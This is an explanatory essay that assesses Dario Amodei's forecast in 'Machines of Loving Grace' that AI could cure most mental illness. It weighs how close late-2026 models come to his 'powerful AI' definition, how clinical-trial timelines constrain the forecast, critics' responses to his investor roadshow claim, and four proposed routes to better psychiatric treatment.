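# Dario Amodei's forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI could cure most mental illness

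## What the essay forecasts and when its clock starts

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a long essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In its second section, on neuroscience and the mind, Amodei guesses that AI could cure or prevent most mental illness within five to ten years. That period starts when AI reaches a level of ability he calls "powerful AI", not when the essay was published, so the forecast has no fixed date until someone can say that such a system exists.

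Amodei wrote the essay to describe what the world might look like if everything goes right. He usually talks about the dangers of AI, and he gives several reasons for having said fairly little about the benefits, including that AI companies praising their own technology can sound like propagandists. But he also thinks people need something to hope for. The essay covers physical health, mental health, poverty, governance and work. He assumes that someone will build powerful AI soon, deliberately leaving aside whether this is true, and asks what would follow.

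In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Amodei said that he chose neuroscience for graduate school because it was "the closest thing to an intelligence that I could actually study". His research was on probes for studying small groups of neurons, so he has first-hand experience of the measuring tools on which much of his argument depends. He then moved into AI, working at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before founding Anthropic with colleagues. He writes that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease and has not followed neuroscience closely in recent years, and he mentions no experience of treating patients.

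### Powerful AI and what holds it back

Amodei defines powerful AI by a list of properties. He expects it to resemble today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though its design might differ.

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials or direct experiments, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
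- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do.

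His short name for all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei argues that how much such a country could get done, and how soon, depends on what else it needs besides intelligence. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots helps little. The "returns to intelligence" on a task are how much faster it gets done when more or better thinking goes into it, and once thinking is plentiful, something else becomes the limiting factor. He rejects the idea that the country would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress and extra intelligence would add very little.

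Amodei lists five factors other than intelligence that could limit progress. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at a fixed rate and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better without a bigger accelerator. The third is intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, clinical-trial requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical law, the only limit he treats as absolute.

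The other four obstacles can ease with time. A capable enough system might work out how to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or improve how trials are run. Amodei therefore expects the obstacles to slow AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. In biology, he thinks the main obstacles are the need for data, the speed of the physical world and complexity, and that human constraints come later, during clinical trials. He then applies the same framework to neuroscience, without separately explaining which obstacles matter most in psychiatry.

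### The forecast and its hedges

The forecast combines two guesses. The first is that human scientists working without AI would be on track to cure or prevent most mental illness in the next 100 years. The second, from the essay's section on biology, is that powerful AI would speed up major discoveries at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. If both are right, AI might cure or prevent most mental illness in 5 to 10 years.

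The figures Amodei commits himself to favour the later end of that range. He supposes that humans alone would need 100 years to solve mental illness, and a tenfold speed-up cuts that to ten. Reaching the goal in five would take a twentyfold speed-up, or a problem that humans alone could solve in 50 years. Amodei says "at least" tenfold and is open to a much larger gain, so five years is still possible.

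Amodei then lists five outcomes. Most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, will probably become curable. Conditions he calls "structural" because they come from how the brain is built, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, will be harder to treat but not impossible. Screening embryos for genetic risk will probably make most mental illness preventable. New drugs and other treatments will also solve everyday problems that fall short of a diagnosis, such as a quick temper or trouble concentrating. Ordinary experience can become much better, with moments of inspiration, love or meditative peace filling a larger share of people's lives.

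Amodei's confidence varies by item. He is "very uncertain" about reshaping an adult brain, and he writes "probably" about curing the major illnesses. His wording is firmest on everyday problems, which he says "will also be solved". In his summary of the section, he expects AI-accelerated neuroscience to "vastly improve treatments for, or even cure" most mental illness, which is softer than the section's central claim. Much better antidepressants without a cure for depression would fit the summary but not the central claim.

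Amodei warns that everything in the essay could very easily be wrong, and he says he would like experts in each field to write a better version, with his as a starting prompt. Readers who quote the forecast without these hedges make it stronger than it was. Still, he insists that he means the predictions earnestly and has tried to ground them in an estimate of how fast each field could move.

Amodei does not expect mind uploading, which means capturing the pattern and dynamics of a human brain and running them as software, within the forecast's window. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but writes that even powerful AI would probably not overcome the technological and societal challenges in 5 to 10 years. He does not specify those challenges. He therefore expects uploading to take longer than curing schizophrenia, which he believes a decade of accelerated science can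 achieve.

### Putting dates on it

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. Adding 5 to 10 years to 2026 gives 2031 to 2036. This agrees with the end of the section on physical health, where he invites readers to imagine his whole list of advances achieved 7 to 12 years after the essay's publication, or late 2031 to late 2036. He calls that schedule "aggressive", and it describes the fast case, not a deadline.

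Amodei's later statements move the start of the forecast period. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei (2026) repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and said it could arrive in as little as one to two years, or considerably later. If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, the earliest dates this allows, the forecast would put a cure for most mental illness somewhere between 2032 and 2038. In June 2026, he still treated powerful AI as a future development, likely if the trend of improvement from increasing computing power continued for another year or two.

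### Has the clock started?

The models of late 2026 are much stronger than any available when Amodei wrote the essay, so they are worth comparing with each property in his definition.

On raw intelligence, AI systems have fully met some of Amodei's examples. They have proved famous open theorems. Mowshowitz's review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

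However, the definition covers most relevant fields, and the models' strength is uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into indexes of ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, behind the older Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was still bad at software engineering. Both comparisons rank models against each other, so they don't show how a model would fare against a Nobel-winning biologist, which is the comparison one would want for mental illness.

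AI falls short more clearly at using a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The improvement is large, but a system that exceeds the most capable humans at everything done through a screen should not lose more than a quarter of the marks. The same weakness would matter in a laboratory, because Amodei's AI has no body and must operate the equipment through a computer.

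The widest gap is in working alone for days or weeks, as a smart employee would. Epoch AI tested this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it sets for people. In the first round, published in October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including both companies' newest. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six met the staff standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

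That last result is strong evidence against the idea that powerful AI has arrived. Epoch's bar is a competent employee, well below a Nobel Prize winner, and the faults Hong describes would seriously hinder a scientist. The test covers only one small organisation with no laboratory, and a model might fail it and still be very useful to neuroscientists. But a broader test also suggests that powerful AI has not arrived. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 16.1% of the 240 projects. The best result was 2.5% when the index began eight months earlier. The 16.1% figure dates from July 2026 and probably understates what AI can do now, because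 Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Speed and the millions of copies are the easiest parts of the definition to satisfy. Amodei noted in 2024 that AI could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20, which is within his range of 10 to 100 times human speed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A country's worth of copies is therefore close, but it is still uncertain whether each copy would be a genius.

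People in the industry disagree about whether recent models count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in work and education, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI. Amodei dislikes the term and has been more cautious about whether models meet his own threshold. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work and went beyond that only in code, and he called the frontier "a little bit uneven".

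On the fairest reading, the clock has not started, though it may be close. Nobody can date the start much more precisely, because Amodei names no test for when a system qualifies, and the properties he requires are arriving years apart. Someone who gives the most weight to mathematical ability could start counting in 2026, while someone who wants an AI that can run a research project unaided would still be waiting.

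The choice of starting date matters when the forecast is shortened. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes a November 2026 video for investors in which Amodei said that mental illness would be a relic of the past in "less than a decade", counting from the present and not from the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, the essay's ten years end in mid-2038, but the period Amodei gave investors ends before November 2036.

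## Could a century of neuroscience fit into ten years?

The essay's forecast and the promise to investors both depend on the estimate that powerful AI would speed up biology's major discoveries at least tenfold. Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most progress, that talent determines how soon they come, and that scientists can pursue many of them at once. He also argues that treatments follow quickly and that neuroscience works like the rest of biology. His argument for faster discovery is stronger than the one for faster treatment.

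### Faster discovery

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. In neuroscience, he names optogenetics, which controls neurons with light; CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent; and expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a microscope can pick out finer detail. He thinks such tools matter so much because they help biologists overcome the complexity and poor data that otherwise hold them back.

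Amodei gives no source for "more than half", and the share would be hard to measure. People remember a tool and forget the thousands of routine experiments it took to learn something with it, so it is easy to overestimate the tool's share. A tool can also take a long time to lead to a treatment. Optogenetics dates from 2005 and transformed research on mice, but psychiatrists still have no optogenetic treatment to prescribe. Amodei would answer that his AI would do more than invent tools. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has people or laboratory robots run them, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means software for analysing data. A virtual biologist would speed up the routine work too, except where that work has to wait for cells to grow.

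Amodei then argues that more talent would bring these discoveries sooner. He writes that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill more than luck, though it might also be that one success brings the money and staff for the next. He adds that many of the discoveries came from makeshift side projects without massive funding, and that many could have been made years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that people had known of since the 1980s. He writes that it took them another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

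The history of CRISPR supports him only partly. In 1987, researchers in Japan noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, whose purpose they didn't know. Biologists first proposed in 2005 that the repeats belonged to an immune system, and experiments confirmed it in 2007. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed in 2012 that the system could cut DNA at a chosen place. So once people understood CRISPR, they needed about five years to find the use, not 25. Some of the earlier delay came from waiting for other laboratories to sequence enough bacteria and viruses to compare. But the comparison was the kind of work AI is good at. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist in Spain, worked out the immune role by matching stretches of bacterial DNA to known viruses in databases, then spent more than a year getting the idea published. Smarter scientists would probably have found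 the use sooner, but without saving the full 25 years.

Amodei also thinks that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could work on them in parallel. He accepts that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that experiments take a minimum amount of time and must be repeated a certain number of times. For these reasons, he finds 100 years of progress in one year very unlikely, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Adding teams lets more projects finish each year but does not shorten any single project.

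This limit matters a lot in psychiatry, where researchers have to find out what goes wrong in an illness, then find a target in the brain, then find a compound that acts on it, and then test the compound in people. Millions of AI copies could work on a thousand of these projects at once, but each project would still take as long as its experiments. Testing a thousand candidate drugs would also require a thousand groups of volunteers.

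### Faster treatment

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to this pace. Amodei concedes that they involve a lot of bureaucracy, but blames much of their slowness on the drugs. Most new drugs barely work, or work ambiguously, so companies need huge studies to show any benefit, and regulators face difficult trade-offs. Treatments that work very well get approved much faster. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, whose approval took nine months and, in his view, arguably should have taken about two. He concludes that delays of about a year per drug are compatible with radical change in 5 to 10 years, if researchers test many drugs in parallel and need only a few tries.

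Statistics support him on the size of trials, because a drug with a larger effect can be tested on fewer patients. In a trial that compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² patients for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Here *d* is the drug's average advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' results vary. Doubling the advantage therefore cuts the trial to a quarter of its size. A drug with an advantage of 0.3 needs about 180 patients per group, one with 0.6 needs about 45, and one with 1.2 needs about 11.

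But a small trial can still take a long time. Doctors who want to know whether patients are still well after two years have to wait two years, however good the drug is. Amodei sees the same problem with ageing, where scientists might double the human lifespan within his forecast period without yet knowing it.

The vaccines also had advantages that few psychiatric drugs will have. Researchers had worked on mRNA and related coronaviruses for years before the pandemic. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the trial results. A laboratory test could confirm whether a volunteer had caught the virus, and so many people were catching it that the trials produced results within months. Even so, Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people, and the United States first granted an emergency authorisation, followed by full approval eight months later.

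### What psychiatric trials look like

Psychiatrists have no laboratory test that shows whether a person's schizophrenia or depression has improved. In schizophrenia trials, a trained interviewer usually rates 30 symptoms, giving a total score between 30 and 210. These scores are noisy, and people given a placebo often improve a lot. Toshi Furukawa and colleagues found in 2016 that 35 to 40% of people on placebo in antidepressant trials saw their symptoms fall by at least half. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues pooled 522 antidepressant trials in 2018 and found that the drugs outperformed placebo by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations.

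The drug Cobenfy is a recent success, and its history supports both sides of the argument. It combines two older compounds, xanomeline and trospium. Eli Lilly tested xanomeline in people with Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s and saw signs that it reduced hallucinations and delusions, but the side effects, especially in the gut, were too severe. Years later, the company Karuna paired it with trospium, a bladder drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain. In a five-week trial with 252 patients, those on the combination improved by 21.2 points and those on placebo by 11.6, an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations.

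The pairing was a clever idea that needed no new tool, and someone could have had it a decade earlier. This is what Amodei means by high returns to intelligence. But Karuna began its first trial of the combination in schizophrenia patients in 2018, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't approve the drug until September 2024. This took six years even though the drug was twice as effective as the average antidepressant and each trial lasted five weeks. The FDA's review took about one year, which is all the time Amodei allows. AI might help to shorten the time spent on recruitment, paperwork and running trials one after another, but it can't shorten the year of following patients to check safety.

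Emraclidine acts on the same family of brain receptors as Cobenfy, and AbbVie paid about $8.7 billion for emraclidine's developer, largely to get the drug. In November 2024, AbbVie announced that emraclidine had failed to beat placebo in two mid-stage trials. In one trial, patients on the higher dose improved by 16.5 points, compared with 13.5 for patients on placebo. The experts had a plausible mechanism, encouraging early results and a similar drug that worked, but they still had to run the trials to find out whether emraclidine worked.

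Amodei writes that his framework applies to neuroscience in the same way as to biology, and for the same reasons. Drug success rates give this some support. The American biotechnology trade association BIO calculated that 7.3% of psychiatric drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 would reach approval, compared with 7.9% of all drugs. Psychiatry differs mainly in the evidence available before a trial begins. Oncologists can study a piece of a tumour, but a mouse cannot report whether it hears voices. Amodei hopes that AI will produce cell models, animal models or simulations that better predict what happens in people, so that researchers need fewer rounds of trials. To build such a model for psychiatry, they would first have to know much more about what causes mental illnesses.

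### How much trials matter

Much depends on how long trials take. Suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test and approve. The total of 12 years fits the usual development time of 10 to 12 years that Shrivastav gives in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*.

| Scenario | Discovery | Trials and approval | One attempt | Three attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
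| No AI speed-up | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 25.2 years |
| Faster discovery and one-year trials | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |

If a treatment takes 12 years, 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval, making discovery ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.4 times faster. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years. A single lucky attempt would fit into Amodei's ten years, but three attempts, each building on the results of the one before, would not. Three would fit only if trials and approval took less than three years each time.

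The example is a little unfair to Amodei, because drugs that fail usually do so before the end of the process. If the first two attempts each failed after 3 years of trials, the total would be 15.2 years instead of 25.2. Companies could also test several drugs at once and might get lucky. But Amodei himself estimates that the work will take "a few tries", and ten years is enough for that only if trials also get much shorter, closer to one year than to Cobenfy's six.

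### What Amodei told investors

Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November 2026. In its roadshow video for investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

This leaves out the essay's central condition, the arrival of powerful AI. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay also set different goals for the four diseases. Most of the essay's hedges are gone too, leaving only "I think" and an "if we do this right" in the next sentence, which is about creating an "age of miracles".

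The phrase "relics of the past" also implies more than a cure. Amodei wrote in 2024 that developing a cure for a disease differs from eradicating it. Mental illness would become a relic only if people everywhere received the treatments.

The November 2036 deadline falls at the late end of the essay's original range, but it now stays fixed even if powerful AI arrives late. If trials and approval take 8 years, as in the invented example, a drug must enter trials by November 2028 to meet the deadline.

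According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

### How experts reacted

Business Insider collected critical responses from doctors and a biotech executive on 11 November, and many more appeared on social media, several of which *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces. The most common objection was that trials take too long. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that the goal would be amazing but was not likely. He called randomised proof in humans the slowest step ("the long pole in the tent") and expects steady, incremental progress. Rod Wong, a doctor who describes himself as an AI bull, expects timelines to get a lot shorter but says developers may not skip steps such as mouse experiments,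 manufacturing and dealings with the FDA.

Ricks also wrote that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page". Rich Law similarly claimed that data exist for less than 1% of biology, and added that a drug needs 5 to 8 years in the clinic. Amodei's answer in the essay is that his AI would run experiments and collect the missing data. But that answer depends on powerful AI existing, and the investors' version does not mention it.

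Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has dismissed such projections as "complete BS". According to Shrivastav, Leiden said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms and asked them to analyse 10,000 compounds, but that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is a fair warning about AI companies' sales pitches, but it is weaker evidence about the essay's forecast, which concerns a far more capable system than those Vertex tried.

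Ricks, Wong, Law and Leiden were all talking about drug development in general. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, discussed mental illness only as one of the four diseases. He called curing all of them in the next ten years "impossible", but said he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health.

Three critics addressed mental illness specifically. Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, said that curing mental illness, cancer or Alzheimer's within ten years was impossible. He also said it was unclear whether people like Amodei know nothing about medicine or are deliberately misleading the public, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic CEO惊人预言：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病和精神疾病！* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the claim about mental illness "absolute fantasy". Alheli Picazo wrote that this is "not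 how mental illness works". The psychiatric trial results are a better reason for doubt than these replies, which add little to the general argument about trials and missing data because none of the three critics explained why mental illness would be harder to cure than the other diseases.

Other critics attacked Amodei's motives. TechSpot reports that the biotech executive Rami Elghandour said making such a claim in a pitch to investors reeked "of desperation". Amodei has a financial interest in optimism, but he published much the same forecast two years before the share sale, so the sale can't be the only reason for it.

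The best-known scientist on Amodei's side is Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Shrivastav reports that Hassabis has spoken of a possible "end of disease" within a decade and thinks AI could cut drug discovery from ten years to a few weeks. The invented example shows the limits of the second claim, and predicting a protein's shape does not show whether a drug will relieve depression. Hassabis also runs an AI company, so he is not a neutral judge.

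Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, quoted by Constantin, where they wrote that AI could "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. Mental illness, the most contested item in Amodei's spoken remark, is not on that list, though the list only gives examples, so the omission is not a retraction.

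In August, before the video came out, Amodei conceded part of the critics' case, acknowledging that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). He said the best response to critics would be to cure cancer and other diseases.

Amodei was also more cautious in later remarks. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that, after Anthropic's shares began trading, he said "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially. He again said the compressed century depended on sufficiently powerful AI. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) quotes another video in which he said it might take five, ten or fifteen years and that he did not know exactly. Fifteen years from November 2026 would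 be 2041, five years after the deadline he gave investors.

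## Four routes from AI to better treatment

Amodei expects AI to improve psychiatric treatment by four routes working together: drugs and genetics, finer tools for recording and controlling neurons, ideas borrowed from AI research, and psychological therapy. The first three depend on discoveries about the brain that nobody has made yet, but researchers can already test AI therapy because it needs no new biology. So far, it has helped modestly with depression, and doctors have linked chatbots to some cases of psychosis.

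### Drugs and genes

Most psychiatric drugs change the effects of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Amodei expects AI to help invent many more of these drugs. Chemists already use software to propose huge numbers of compounds and predict which will bind to a chosen receptor, so they need to make and test only the most promising ones.

Psychiatric drugs designed this way have reached human trials. HealthExec's *Making history* describes DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder, as the first AI-created drug to enter phase 1, the initial safety trial in people. Japan's Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Britain's Exscientia finished the exploratory research in less than a year, instead of the usual four or five. But the trial, which began in 2020, did not meet Sumitomo's criteria, and the company dropped the drug. The two companies also designed DSP-0038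 for psychosis in people with Alzheimer's disease. According to MedPath, it acts on two serotonin receptors and has also entered phase 1. Phase 1 trials are too small and short to show whether a drug relieves symptoms.

Ulotaront, a drug for schizophrenia, got much further. The American company PsychoGenics found it by filming mice that had received various compounds and using machine learning to compare their behaviour with that of mice on known psychiatric drugs. This method can find a useful drug before anyone knows which receptor to target. Ulotaront clearly beat placebo in a trial with 245 patients, but it failed two larger trials in 2023. In one, symptom scores improved by an average of 19.6 points on the higher dose and 19.3 on placebo.

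AI therefore seems able to shorten the search for a molecule, but psychiatrists' bigger problem is knowing what the molecule should do. Both Exscientia compounds acted on serotonin receptors that drug companies had studied for decades. Even companies with the best AI tools are at an early stage. IntuitionLabs reports that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis built on AlphaFold, had not given a drug to any patient by mid-2026.

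Genetics could supply better targets. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that pools DNA data, linked 287 regions of the genome to schizophrenia in 2022. In 2025, it reported nearly 700 genetic variants associated with depression, using data from more than 680,000 people with the condition. Most of these variants raise risk only slightly. Most also lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins, so researchers have to work out which gene each variant affects, in which cells and at what age.

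AI can help with the first of these steps. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would alter gene activity. But a change in gene activity is several steps from a symptom such as hearing voices, and some of the relevant changes probably happen before birth, so a drug given to adults would come too late.

### Recording and controlling neurons

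The second route is to measure what many individual neurons are doing and then change it. Researchers can do this on a large scale only in animals.

| Method | Subject | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels, a thin silicon probe | Mouse | A few hundred per probe |
| Light beads microscopy | Mouse | Up to about 1 million, roughly twice a second |
| Light-sheet microscopy | Zebrafish larva | About 80,000, most of the brain |
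| Neuropixels during brain surgery | Human | Up to a few hundred |

In the largest project with probes, published in 2025, the International Brain Laboratory recorded from 139 mice as they made simple decisions. It picked up signals from more than 600,000 neurons, though never all at once, and could cleanly separate about 75,000 of them. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. In one of the larger human studies, from 2023, researchers recorded 685 neurons at nine sites while patients listened to sentences. The patients were already having brain surgery, as is usual for such recordings.

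Amodei also mentions molecular ticker tapes, molecules that a cell keeps lengthening, adding a mark when it is active, a little like tree rings. In 2023, two American teams reported protein chains that work this way. The chains record changes in gene activity over hours or days, whereas neurons fire in milliseconds. Researchers also have to remove the tissue to read the chains.

Controlling human neurons is harder still. Optogenetics requires a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the cells, and a source of light. Doctors have used it in people's eyes, and in 2021 it restored some vision to a blind man. The methods psychiatrists can use today are much coarser. ConsultantLive reports that in early 2026 the FDA approved ProlivRx, a device for treating depression at home by stimulating nerves in the head through the skin. Magnetic stimulation reaches the brain itself but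 affects huge numbers of neurons at once.

A 2021 experiment illustrates what Amodei hopes for. Katherine Scangos and colleagues implanted electrodes in a woman with severe depression and found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms. They then set a device to stimulate a different region whenever the pattern appeared, and she improved quickly. But she was only one patient, and the result might not hold in a larger trial. In an earlier trial of ordinary deep brain stimulation in 90 people with depression, 20% of those who received stimulation responded within six months, compared with 17% of those whose device was off.

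Amodei writes that tools for use in living humans are likely to bring rapid progress. Such tools are the weak point of the second route, because AI can analyse recordings and design better probes, but using the probes still requires opening a patient's skull.

### Ideas from AI research

Amodei's third route treats AI as a source of ideas about the brain. Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that learn, and he thinks the basic question about both is how those units work together to perform important computations. Real neurons differ from artificial ones in many ways, such as communicating in spikes and operating differently under the influence of neurotransmitters, but he strongly suspects that scientists can ignore these details in most of the interesting questions about circuits. If he is right, interpretability research, which works out what happens inside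 a trained artificial network, could help neuroscientists understand the brain. Artificial networks are also much easier to study than brains, because a researcher can inspect every unit and switch off any of them.

He draws a second lesson from how AI systems learn. A language model trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text also learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, without anyone programming them in. Amodei concludes that a simple objective and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. He would therefore like neuroscientists to focus more on the brain's learning objective and initial structure, and less on the details of the resulting computations. This is in slight tension with his enthusiasm for interpretability, which studies those details.

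His evidence for the analogy is that scientists had recently rediscovered in mice a mechanism first found in AI systems. He doesn't name it in the text, but he almost certainly means high-low frequency detectors. In 2021, interpretability researchers including Chris Olah, one of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic, described these units in a network trained to classify photographs. They respond when one side of a small patch has fine texture and the other side is smooth. This contrast often marks an object's edge, for example where a sharp subject meets a blurred background.

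A team including Andreas Tolias of Stanford University then found similar cells in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The team trained an artificial network to predict how each neuron would respond to an image, and used it to search for very different images that would all excite the same neuron. The team then showed the mice those images to check the predictions. Many neurons responded to two-part patterns, with one half fixed and the other free to shift. Scientific Frontline's *How mice see* (2026) quotes Tolias as saying that the cells respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026.

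This is good evidence that the two kinds of network can arrive at the same solution, but weaker evidence that interpretability speeds up neuroscience, because the mouse team found the cells with its own methods and then noted the resemblance. Some overlap is also unsurprising because both networks process images, whereas nobody has a comparable artificial network that develops schizophrenia.

The artificial network that stood in for the mouse may matter more. In related work from 2025, Tolias and colleagues built a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, using more than 900 minutes of brain activity recorded from eight mice as they watched action films such as *Mad Max*, according to eeNews Europe. Although the team trained the model only on neural activity, it could also predict the location and type of thousands of cells and the connections between them, Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse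 Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* reports. The researchers confirmed these predictions with an electron microscope. Scientists can try far more experiments on such a model than on a mouse, then run only the most useful ones on the animal.

Many neuroscientists doubt that artificial networks resemble the brain as closely as Amodei thinks. David Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that neurons are not as simple as the units in artificial networks. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks can predict brain activity well and still recognise objects differently from people, relying more on texture and less on shape. Neuroscientists have adopted Amodei's second lesson more than he supposes. In 2019, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed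 studying the brain through its objectives, learning rules and architecture, which is close to what he recommends.

The most serious objection for psychiatry is that the details Amodei wants to ignore include neurotransmitters, which most psychiatric drugs act on. He himself says that mental illness probably comes from a mixture of faulty biochemistry and a high-level fault in the network. A model that leaves out the biochemistry could help only with the network fault.

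Understanding a circuit in the visual cortex is also very far from treating psychosis. Experimenters can choose exactly what a mouse sees and measure how its neurons respond. In psychosis, they don't know which circuits are at fault, or whether the same ones are at fault in everyone with the diagnosis. Even if they knew, they would still need a drug or device to correct the problem. Researchers linked antipsychotics to dopamine in the 1960s, but the first schizophrenia drug that works in a fundamentally different way, Cobenfy, wasn't approved until 2024.

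### Therapy by chatbot

Amodei's fourth route is behavioural. He expects AI to develop new kinds of therapy, help patients stick to existing ones, and act as a coach that studies how people interact and helps them become more effective.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, with colleagues at Dartmouth College, ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot, Therabot, based on generative AI. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 could use Therabot as much as they liked, while the other 104 waited for access. Users improved by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

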